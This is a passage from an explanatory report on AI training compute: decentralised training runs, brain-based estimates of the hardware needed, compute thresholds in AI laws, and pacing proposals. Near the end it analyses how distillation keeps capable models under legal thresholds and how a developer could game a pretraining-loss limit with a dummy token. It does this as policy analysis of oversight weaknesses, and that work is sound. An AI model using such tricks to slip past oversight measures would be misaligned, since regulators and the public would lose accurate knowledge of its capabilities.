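| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 160 B200s |
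| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 A100s |
| Pluralis's open run | 7.5 billion | – | – | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs |

Epoch AI's range for the runs before Covenant-72B goes up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so its record depends on how one counts.

Parameter counts can make a training run look much bigger than it is. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the run described there the largest of its kind, but Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money. Eight RTX 5090s could do the same amount of arithmetic in 12 days if they had enough memory. The run did show that a large model can be trained when it is split across separate machines. Its 48 chips were in separate machines spread over five data centres, and they trained about 65% as fast as chips with dedicated links would have. 0G, which promotes another method, advertises 107 billion parameters but describes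 its work as a training framework, not a finished model.

Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, though Llama 2 was slightly ahead on several other tests. Meta trained Llama 2 in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B had the benefit of newer data, so the comparison can't show how much the slow connections reduced efficiency. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested did far worse, scoring 24% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%.

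Only one run in the table, by Pluralis, relied on consumer cards. It used computers around the world that could drop out at any time, so Pluralis had to write new software to cope. In principle, anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but Cruz estimates the cost of renting the required hardware at about $50 an hour per participant.

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B, and the illustrative frontier run takes about a hundred times as much. Even Marin's run, which uses donated chips in the conventional way, takes about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

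### How far could these networks grow?

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The latest runs suggest a slower pace. Compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or a little under fivefold a year, which is no faster than the growth in compute for frontier models. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the early growth started from tiny experiments and was always likely to slow.

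The techniques are probably good enough for much larger runs, and Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is finding enough participants. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days would take 40,000 RTX 5090s with no loss of efficiency, or 240,000 if efficiency fell sixfold. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, which would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network, whose participants are paid, has equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt data centre. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doubts that they will reach the frontier this decade.

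Large companies have little reason to train over the public internet, because they can afford data centres. They use similar methods to link their own sites, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from volunteer projects. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its version, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained more than 20 times faster than conventional methods over slow connections. The method can also combine different generations of chips in one run, so older hardware stays useful.

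A network can match a fixed capability sooner if it grows while training methods improve, because the two gains multiply. If the compute required fell to a third each year, a network the size of Covenant-72B's would need about four years to match today's illustrative frontier run. If the network also grew fivefold a year, it would need less than two. A network of 1,700 RTX 5090s, about as many cards as Pluralis had, could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days at 40% utilisation. The illustrative run needs 24 times as much. If the requirement fell at the same rate, closing that gap would take about three years, or longer if slow connections waste much of the compute.

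## What does the human brain suggest about the least hardware that could suffice?

The human brain can give some idea of how little hardware a much better method would need, which trends in today's methods can't show. It learns languages, runs companies and does science on about 20 watts, roughly a thirtieth of what an RTX 5090 draws. If computers can in principle do whatever the brain does, then the amount of computation the brain performs is enough for human-level intelligence, given the right algorithm.

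The human brain gives an upper bound on the computing power needed, and the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. From studying that bridge, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you wouldn't know whether half as many would do.

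The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Superhuman chess programs probably have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between brain cells. People surely use their brains more efficiently for science than for chess, but nobody knows how much more.

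### Carlsmith's estimate

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He gives most weight to a method that counts the signals between brain cells. The steps are in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron sends 0.1 to 1 of them per second. The number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second is therefore

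(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1) = 10^13 to 10^15.

A simple model needs about 1 FLOP per arriving spike, to weight the signal by the synapse's strength. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires fits within the same range. He guesses that learning does too, and that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, add little because most are slow or imprecise.

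The table compares this range with his other estimates and with the peak 16-bit speed of the RTX 5090.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Equivalent in RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals | 10^13–10^17 | 0.05–480 |
| Scaling up a simple model of the retina | 10^12–10^15 | 0.005–5 |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16–10^20 | 48–480,000 |
| Scaling up an image classifier to match the visual cortex and then the brain | 10^13–3 × 10^17 | 0.05–1,400 |
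| Comparing communication in brains and supercomputers | 10^16–3 × 10^17 | 48–1,400 |
| Physical limit on 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | 33 million |

The last row is based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do at most 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second if each operation erases one bit, or about 10^21 if each erases eight. The brain may not work through anything like ordinary operations, so Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict limit.

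Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. Five RTX 5090s can do 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^21 takes about as many chips as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has. The wide gap between the two figures reflects how little anyone understands the brain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but at the time of the report nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. When two researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor, where they could observe everything, they still failed to work out how it processed information.

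### Byrnes's case for one gaming card

Steven Byrnes, whose breakdown of algorithmic progress was discussed earlier, thinks a single gaming card is probably enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates the hardware needed to run an AI as good at original science as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming researchers have known how to build one for about three years. He gives a 75% chance that a computer with one RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a top gaming computer of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

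To estimate how much arithmetic the brain needs, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but uses the lower figure for synapses, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 arriving spikes per second. If each spike takes 1 FLOP, the brain needs at most 10^14 FLOP/s, compared with the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 can do.

Byrnes considers even this figure far too high, because it measures the computation needed to imitate neurons, and a programmer could implement the underlying method directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them takes thousands of times as much work. He guesses that the direct approach would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100, though he offers no calculation for that number.

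His estimate of memory is more surprising. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but Byrnes thinks an adult has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 GB:

1. About a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities.
2. GPT-3 would probably shrink to about 100 GB with little loss, and it knows perhaps 100 times as much of this material as any person. A person's share is therefore about 1 GB.
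3. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the total is about 10 GB.

As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. An RTX 4090 could read all of that from memory 100 times a second.

This amounts to one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes says the density is low because synapses calculate as well as store information, so a piece of knowledge used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex also seems to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas a program can store one edge detector and reuse it everywhere.

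Step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. One commenter objected that it assumes a 2022 language model already held everything needed for human-level language, which is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes asked in reply what information could be missing, since models for recognising speech, segmenting images and controlling robots all fit in less than a gigabyte.

In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take up 3 GB, so Byrnes raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 GB to 100 GB. He also conceded that he had confused how much useful information a brain has stored with how much it can store. A learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many possible explanations, most of which turn out to be wrong. This would explain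 why training a large model and then distilling it works better than training a small one from scratch.

Byrnes didn't change his probabilities after the corrections, but they do affect the hardware needed. At 100 GB, the knowledge no longer fits on one RTX 5090 and would need four. A single card could still work if most of the knowledge stayed in the computer's ordinary memory until the program needed it. Byrnes thinks human memory works similarly, since people often can't recall something until a hint brings it back.

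Other estimates were far apart. In January 2023 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, or about 1,400 RTX 5090s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wouldn't be surprised if people eventually found a way to run such an AI on a home computer from 1995.

### An undiscovered approach

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never reach superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field). He expects researchers to find a different approach, closer to how the brain learns, probably within 5 to 25 years, which would abruptly reduce the computing power needed.

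Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the brain fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, and people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to the brain. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

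Byrnes predicts that an AI based on this core would need only about one consumer GPU, even to train from scratch, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. One RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation would need more than seven years to do that much computation. Ten H100s, which Byrnes considers a more realistic set-up, would need about two months. He thinks that once the approach did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most 30 more person-years of research.

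Byrnes uses the brain as evidence that a different approach to AI would need much less computing power, so he could be right about that even if he is wrong about the limits of language models.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, proposes one candidate, which is to train extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with very large adjustments at each step. The aim is for the network to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. If it worked, it might save a lot of computation and data, but such a large network would need a lot of memory.

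### Sparse signals and scarce memory

A critic in the comments on Byrnes's 2023 post accepted the figure of 10^14 synaptic signals per second but argued that a GPU can't process them efficiently. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, and few connections carry a signal at any moment. GPUs reach their advertised speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers. A grid with an entry for every possible local connection would have about 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Updating it 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times what Byrnes allowed.

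Memory bandwidth is also a problem. The critic estimated that running one copy of a brain-like model would require fetching about a byte from memory for every operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. That would take 100 RTX 4090s, or about 56 RTX 5090s. As with language models, a data centre running many copies at once could share the fetched data among them, but someone running a single copy at home couldn't.

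Both calculations assume that the program copies the brain's wiring. Byrnes thinks it could instead store the learned information directly, which would take much less space. The critic replied that compactly stored information takes more calculation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but the computer has to run the whole network to work out the colour of one point. A lookup table takes up more space but gives the answer in a few steps.

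Byrnes tested this against GPT-3. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and a tenth of the cortex handles language, the brain uses about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for a thought about language. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards for one token takes about 10^12 FLOP by the usual rule, and Byrnes's own estimate was lower. GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly, yet it doesn't seem to use more arithmetic than the brain. The comparison is loose, because one token may not be equivalent to a whole thought. The critic agreed that the two figures were about equal given the uncertainty, but noted that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. Its extra synapses may make that possible.

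If the critic is right and a program needs one byte for every synapse, it needs 100 TB of memory. It would take more than 3,000 RTX 5090s to hold that much, which rules out a home computer. But five of Nvidia's Rubin racks hold slightly more than 100 TB, so even then one human-level AI would need a server room rather than a giant data centre.

Electricity is a weaker objection. Byrnes calculates that a chip a thousand times less efficient than the brain would use 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

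### What evolution already paid for

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If its design depends on many finely adjusted details, researchers might need an enormous search to find an equivalent, and knowing how little computation the finished brain uses wouldn't help them find it.

Byrnes accepts that some of the details matter but thinks a small team could settle them by trial and error. Much of what evolution had to work out, such as how to supply a larger brain with blood, is also irrelevant to a computer. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls evolution "insanely inefficient" as a search, though another commenter pointed out that evolution had far more data than one lifetime provides. Nobody has found the brain's learning algorithm after decades of research, which suggests that the search is difficult,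 though not necessarily that it takes a lot of computing power.

Greenblatt's main objection is that the first version of a new approach would be inefficient. He suggests it might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match the best experts. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a large cluster to train an AI that automates much of AI research. He points to Go, where he estimates that getting from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more compute.

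Byrnes replies that early versions would do nothing that language models can't already do, so they would attract little attention or money until nearly every part was in place. One commenter doubts this because evolution builds brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. Another answers that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece goes in.

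Greenblatt's account seems more likely, since new methods in AI have usually started out crude and improved over years. But it is about who builds advanced AI first, so small hardware could still catch up later if the brain argument is sound. How much software can improve is also disputed. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement before further progress requires new kinds of hardware.

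### A childhood's worth of computation

The estimates of 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s are for running a mind that has already learned. Multiplying the brain's speed by the length of a childhood gives an estimate of the computation needed for learning. Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by adulthood, or 10^24 to the nearest power of ten. The table shows how long eight RTX 5090s at 40% utilisation would take to do the same amount of arithmetic.

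| Brain's speed in FLOP/s | Total over 20 years | Time on eight RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's main range) | 6 × 10^21 | Under 4 months |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6 × 10^22 | 3 years |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 6 × 10^23 | 30 years |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 6 × 10^25 | 3,000 years |

Developers years ago passed the central estimate of the compute a human brain uses in childhood. Training GPT-4 took about 30 times that much, and training Grok 4 took about 800 times. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, took slightly less than the estimate and performs like a language model from 2023.

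So a shortage of arithmetic probably isn't what keeps today's methods from learning as people do. People also learn from far less text. Someone who took in 30,000 words a day for 20 years would get through about 300 million tokens, while the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples trained on 15 trillion. A method that used data as efficiently as a child's brain could greatly reduce the computing power needed for training. The comparison doesn't show how to find that method, or whether it would run well on a GPU. It also leaves out what evolution contributed and what a child learns from sight, sound and handling objects.

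Byrnes also points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as the engineer then uses in a year of work, whereas training the 30-billion-parameter model takes as much as running one copy for 28,000 years. One explanation for this odd difference is that a brain of human size would ideally go on learning for millions of years, but people don't live that long. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the answer. If a new approach had a ratio closer to the brain's, anyone with enough hardware to run a human-level AI could also train one by waiting a while or adding a few more cards.

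In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figures to forecast when people would be able to afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One anchor assumed that training would take about as much computation as a human lifetime, and another assumed as much as the whole of evolution. Others were estimates of how much training a model would need with existing methods if it did about as much computation per second as the brain. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

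The lifetime anchor matters most for small hardware, and experiments on that scale have become affordable. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that the brain's computation over a human lifetime comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Renting that much computing power cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At that price, many more groups could test whether a brain-like method works at full scale. Even if progress with current methods stalled, he would give about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade.

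## What happens to laws based on training compute when less of it is needed?

Several governments decide which AI models need extra safety measures by how many FLOP the developer used to train them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- or tenfold a year, an equally dangerous model may need far less compute than the legal threshold a few years after a law passes, even if it would have exceeded the threshold at the time.

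### The thresholds in force

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework |
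| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

In the EU, exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the Act, a company can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't legally a frontier model in California, however capable it is.

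Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 applies to a company once it has started training one model above that threshold, so it probably still applies to Anthropic because of its largest models. But the duty to publish a report with each new model covers only frontier models, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside it.

The 10^26 figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considers the order a useful precedent because it showed that a government can run a reporting system of this kind.

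### Why lawmakers count operations

The main defence of these thresholds is the 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler. They accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, but argue that a regulator needs a cheap way to pick out the few models worth a closer look, and that compute does this better than anything else. They say the regulator should then use tests and risk assessments, not the FLOP count, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

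A big advantage of compute is that developers can calculate it in advance. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer knows the model will be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The developer can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. It is also hard to cut compute without making the model worse, and a cloud company can check how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

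Thresholds also spare small developers, who can't afford enough compute to reach them. At the rental price used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 FLOP about $14 million. A university group with a budget of $1 million can be fairly sure that the rules don't apply to it.

Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers' figures for training compute and have no independent technical means of checking them. Developers and regulators also have to agree on what to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning took so little compute and other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. The broader definitions look better now that reinforcement learning is a large part of training. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP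 on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is above California's threshold, but would be below it if only pretraining counted.

Distillation can get around even a broad definition of training compute. Suppose a company trains a very large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text to train a smaller one. If the large model has 500 billion active parameters, generating the text takes 10^24 FLOP. Even counting that, the smaller model's total might be under 10^25 FLOP, though it owes much of its ability to the larger run. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, as long as their compute cost more than $5 million.

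Most people who modify somebody else's published model are exempt too. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they become responsible for a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A thorough fine-tuning can take about 1% of that original compute.

### A fixed line after two years

The table shows how the training compute needed for a capability that takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today would compare with an unchanged legal threshold in two years. It uses the two rates of efficiency improvement that seemed reasonable, one for pretraining alone and one for recent capabilities in general.

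| | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed for the same capability | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| Cost at today's rental price | $16 million | $1.4 million |
| Effective compute of a model just under the line, by today's methods | 9 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

At the tenfold rate, a company could train the same model for $1.4 million without having to tell anyone. A richer company could stay just under the legal limit and train a model that would have needed a hundred times that much compute two years earlier. Neither would be evading the law by using the best methods available.

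The actual thresholds are already a few years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order would now take about 4 × 10^24. If it falls tenfold a year, the figure is about 10^23. In 2023 nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, so the order's drafters were guessing at what such a model could do. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above that threshold.

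Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to risk, pointing to small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which came out the next year and took about a fifth as much compute to train by the 6 × N × D rule. Hooker also expected fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly.

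Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker attacks a use of thresholds that few people propose, and that a filter does little damage by sending some harmless models for inspection if the inspection then clears them. This is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, but a weaker one to Hooker's examples, because a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't get inspected. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the link weakens a lot in the time it takes to pass a law.

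### Down or up?

A law's training-compute threshold has to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given capability if the law is to keep covering that capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the threshold has to be divided by nine every two years.

Lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient would bring too many models under the law. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, and its database is far from complete at that level. The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing 4.6-fold a year. If the threshold fell threefold a year while that growth continued, the ratio between the two would grow almost 14-fold a year. Regulators would soon spend most of their time on models far behind the frontier.

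A fixed training-compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by forecasting each year's largest training run and assuming that other models would be spread below it much as they had been in the past.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
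| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the number of models above the threshold roughly doubles every year. These figures could be too low, because they leave out less prominent models and count all versions trained from the same base model as one, which a law might not do. But the projection predates the disclosure about Claude. If other developers have also been training good models with less compute than outsiders thought, fewer models will exceed the threshold than projected.

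One reason to raise the threshold is that more models exceed it. Heim and Koessler add that experience may show models of a certain size to be fairly harmless, and that society may adapt, for example by fixing the software flaws that a model could exploit. They also note that as hardware gets cheaper, smaller companies that can less easily afford to comply will be able to use the same number of FLOP. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

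A law could also use a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run. This would keep the work manageable, since Epoch AI's median scenario has only 11 notable models a year above that threshold by 2030. But it would favour the developers who are hardest to catch, those who build leading models with less compute. If the largest run of 2026 took 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, as the trend since Grok 4 suggests, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and most Claude models would be well below it despite being among the best in the world.

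Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. Regulators who want to examine new capabilities when they first appear can raise the threshold and concentrate on the leading developers. To control every model above a fixed level of danger, they have to lower it, and the law will eventually cover more developers than any regulator can supervise.

### The dispute over 10^25

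Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家. He added that relying on this number had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently.

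David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had attacked the idea four days earlier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that rules written for the most advanced systems would also apply to smaller firms and independent developers. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so rich laboratories could absorb it more easily and would gain an advantage. According to the report, leading models are trained with about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

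That hundredfold gap is doubtful. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed line of 10^25, and McCandlish said that some took considerably less. It is therefore not obvious that the line is set at the level of second-rate models.

Sacks's point about costs is stronger, but how strong depends on what the law requires and which companies it covers. A company that can rent $14 million of chips for one training run, and pay for the experiments before it, can probably afford to write a safety framework and report accidents. Paying outside experts to test whether every model could help with biological weapons would be a much bigger burden. The word "large" in Anthropic's proposal also matters, because defining it by revenue, as SB 53 does, would exempt most start-ups however much compute they use for training.

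Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would offset only about two years of efficiency gains at threefold a year, or one year at tenfold. It would also have missed Magic's unusually efficient run, which used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold would have to be nearly seventy times lower still to cover that run.

### Counting the developer's money

A law can apply to companies instead of models. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The governor's amendments replaced that threshold with $500 million in annual revenue, which brought the law closer to California's.

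New York and California still also require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP). If they dropped that condition, efficiency gains would matter much less. Anthropic's research compute in 2025 cost about thirty times as much as one run of 10^26 FLOP, so a company like that would be covered even if all its models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Revenue and spending are also already audited, unlike FLOP.

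Spending on AI research seems a better test than revenue because it shows more directly who might produce something new. A revenue threshold would miss a laboratory with rich investors and no products, and could cover a large retailer that fine-tunes a small model for customer service.

Neither test helps once a dangerous capability is cheap to reproduce. In the two-year example, a company with $1.4 million could train a model that now costs $140 million, and no sensible test of company size would cover that company. Company tests suit a law meant for examining capabilities when they first appear.

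### Testing the model itself

If lawmakers are worried about what a model can do, the obvious solution is to test it. The result of a capability test doesn't depend on whether the developer used 10^26 or 10^23 FLOP for training, so the law wouldn't need updating as training methods improve.

Simple tests take little compute. If a model with 30 billion parameters answers 1,000 questions and writes 30,000 tokens for each, it uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. A law could require a short automated test for every new model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and a thorough one only for those that scored well. This would screen many more models than today's laws do, at little cost to small developers.

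But a low score on an automated test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The developer might not have tried hard to bring out the model's full abilities, and someone could fine-tune it afterwards. Thorough tests need experts and time. Heim and Koessler also object that a capability test can't serve as the first filter, because the developer needs to know early whether it must secure its data centre and notify the government. They propose using compute to choose which models to test, and the results to decide what happens next. This works as long as the dangerous models are above the compute threshold, so the threshold still has to come down as efficiency improves.

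### Limits on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he also proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The commitment would be voluntary, not a law, and would hold models back instead of just triggering inspections.

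Loss has a big advantage over FLOP because it reflects effective compute, falling when a developer finds better methods or data as well as when it uses more compute. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the FLOP would still reach a loss limit at the same level of ability. Companies can also measure loss before they release a model. Anthropic's published curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

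Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to using loss, because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, developers can easily manipulate it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. The limit might therefore slow the better understood part of training and speed up reinforcement learning.

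Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because open-weight models still improve at a fixed loss. He isn't sure that this applies to closed models, especially if a cap left their developers with nothing else to improve.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how easily a developer could manipulate this measure. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but there are subtler tricks. A developer could make its model always give 10% of the probability to a meaningless token, and remove that token when customers use the model. While the token is there, every real token gets 0.9 times its proper probability,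 which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. At the recent pace of OpenAI's curve, that would hide eight months of progress.

Mowshowitz points out that a model's score depends on its training data as well as its tokens, which complicates comparisons between companies. But Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily put together a shared test text.

Larsen and colleagues worry more that, while the limit is in force, researchers would keep finding better methods without using them in large runs. If these methods improved efficiency tenfold during a one-year pause, the first company to break the agreement could make a tenfold jump at once, and so could a thief who stole the methods. They still favour a limit on loss, because a delay is useful even if developers later make up some of the lost progress. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better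 pretraining methods.

### Caps on research compute

Two weeks earlier, the same group published a proposal to restrict that research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, including experiments, training new models, and preparing data for them. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. In the paper's made-up example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

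The cap would work as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and who ran it.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

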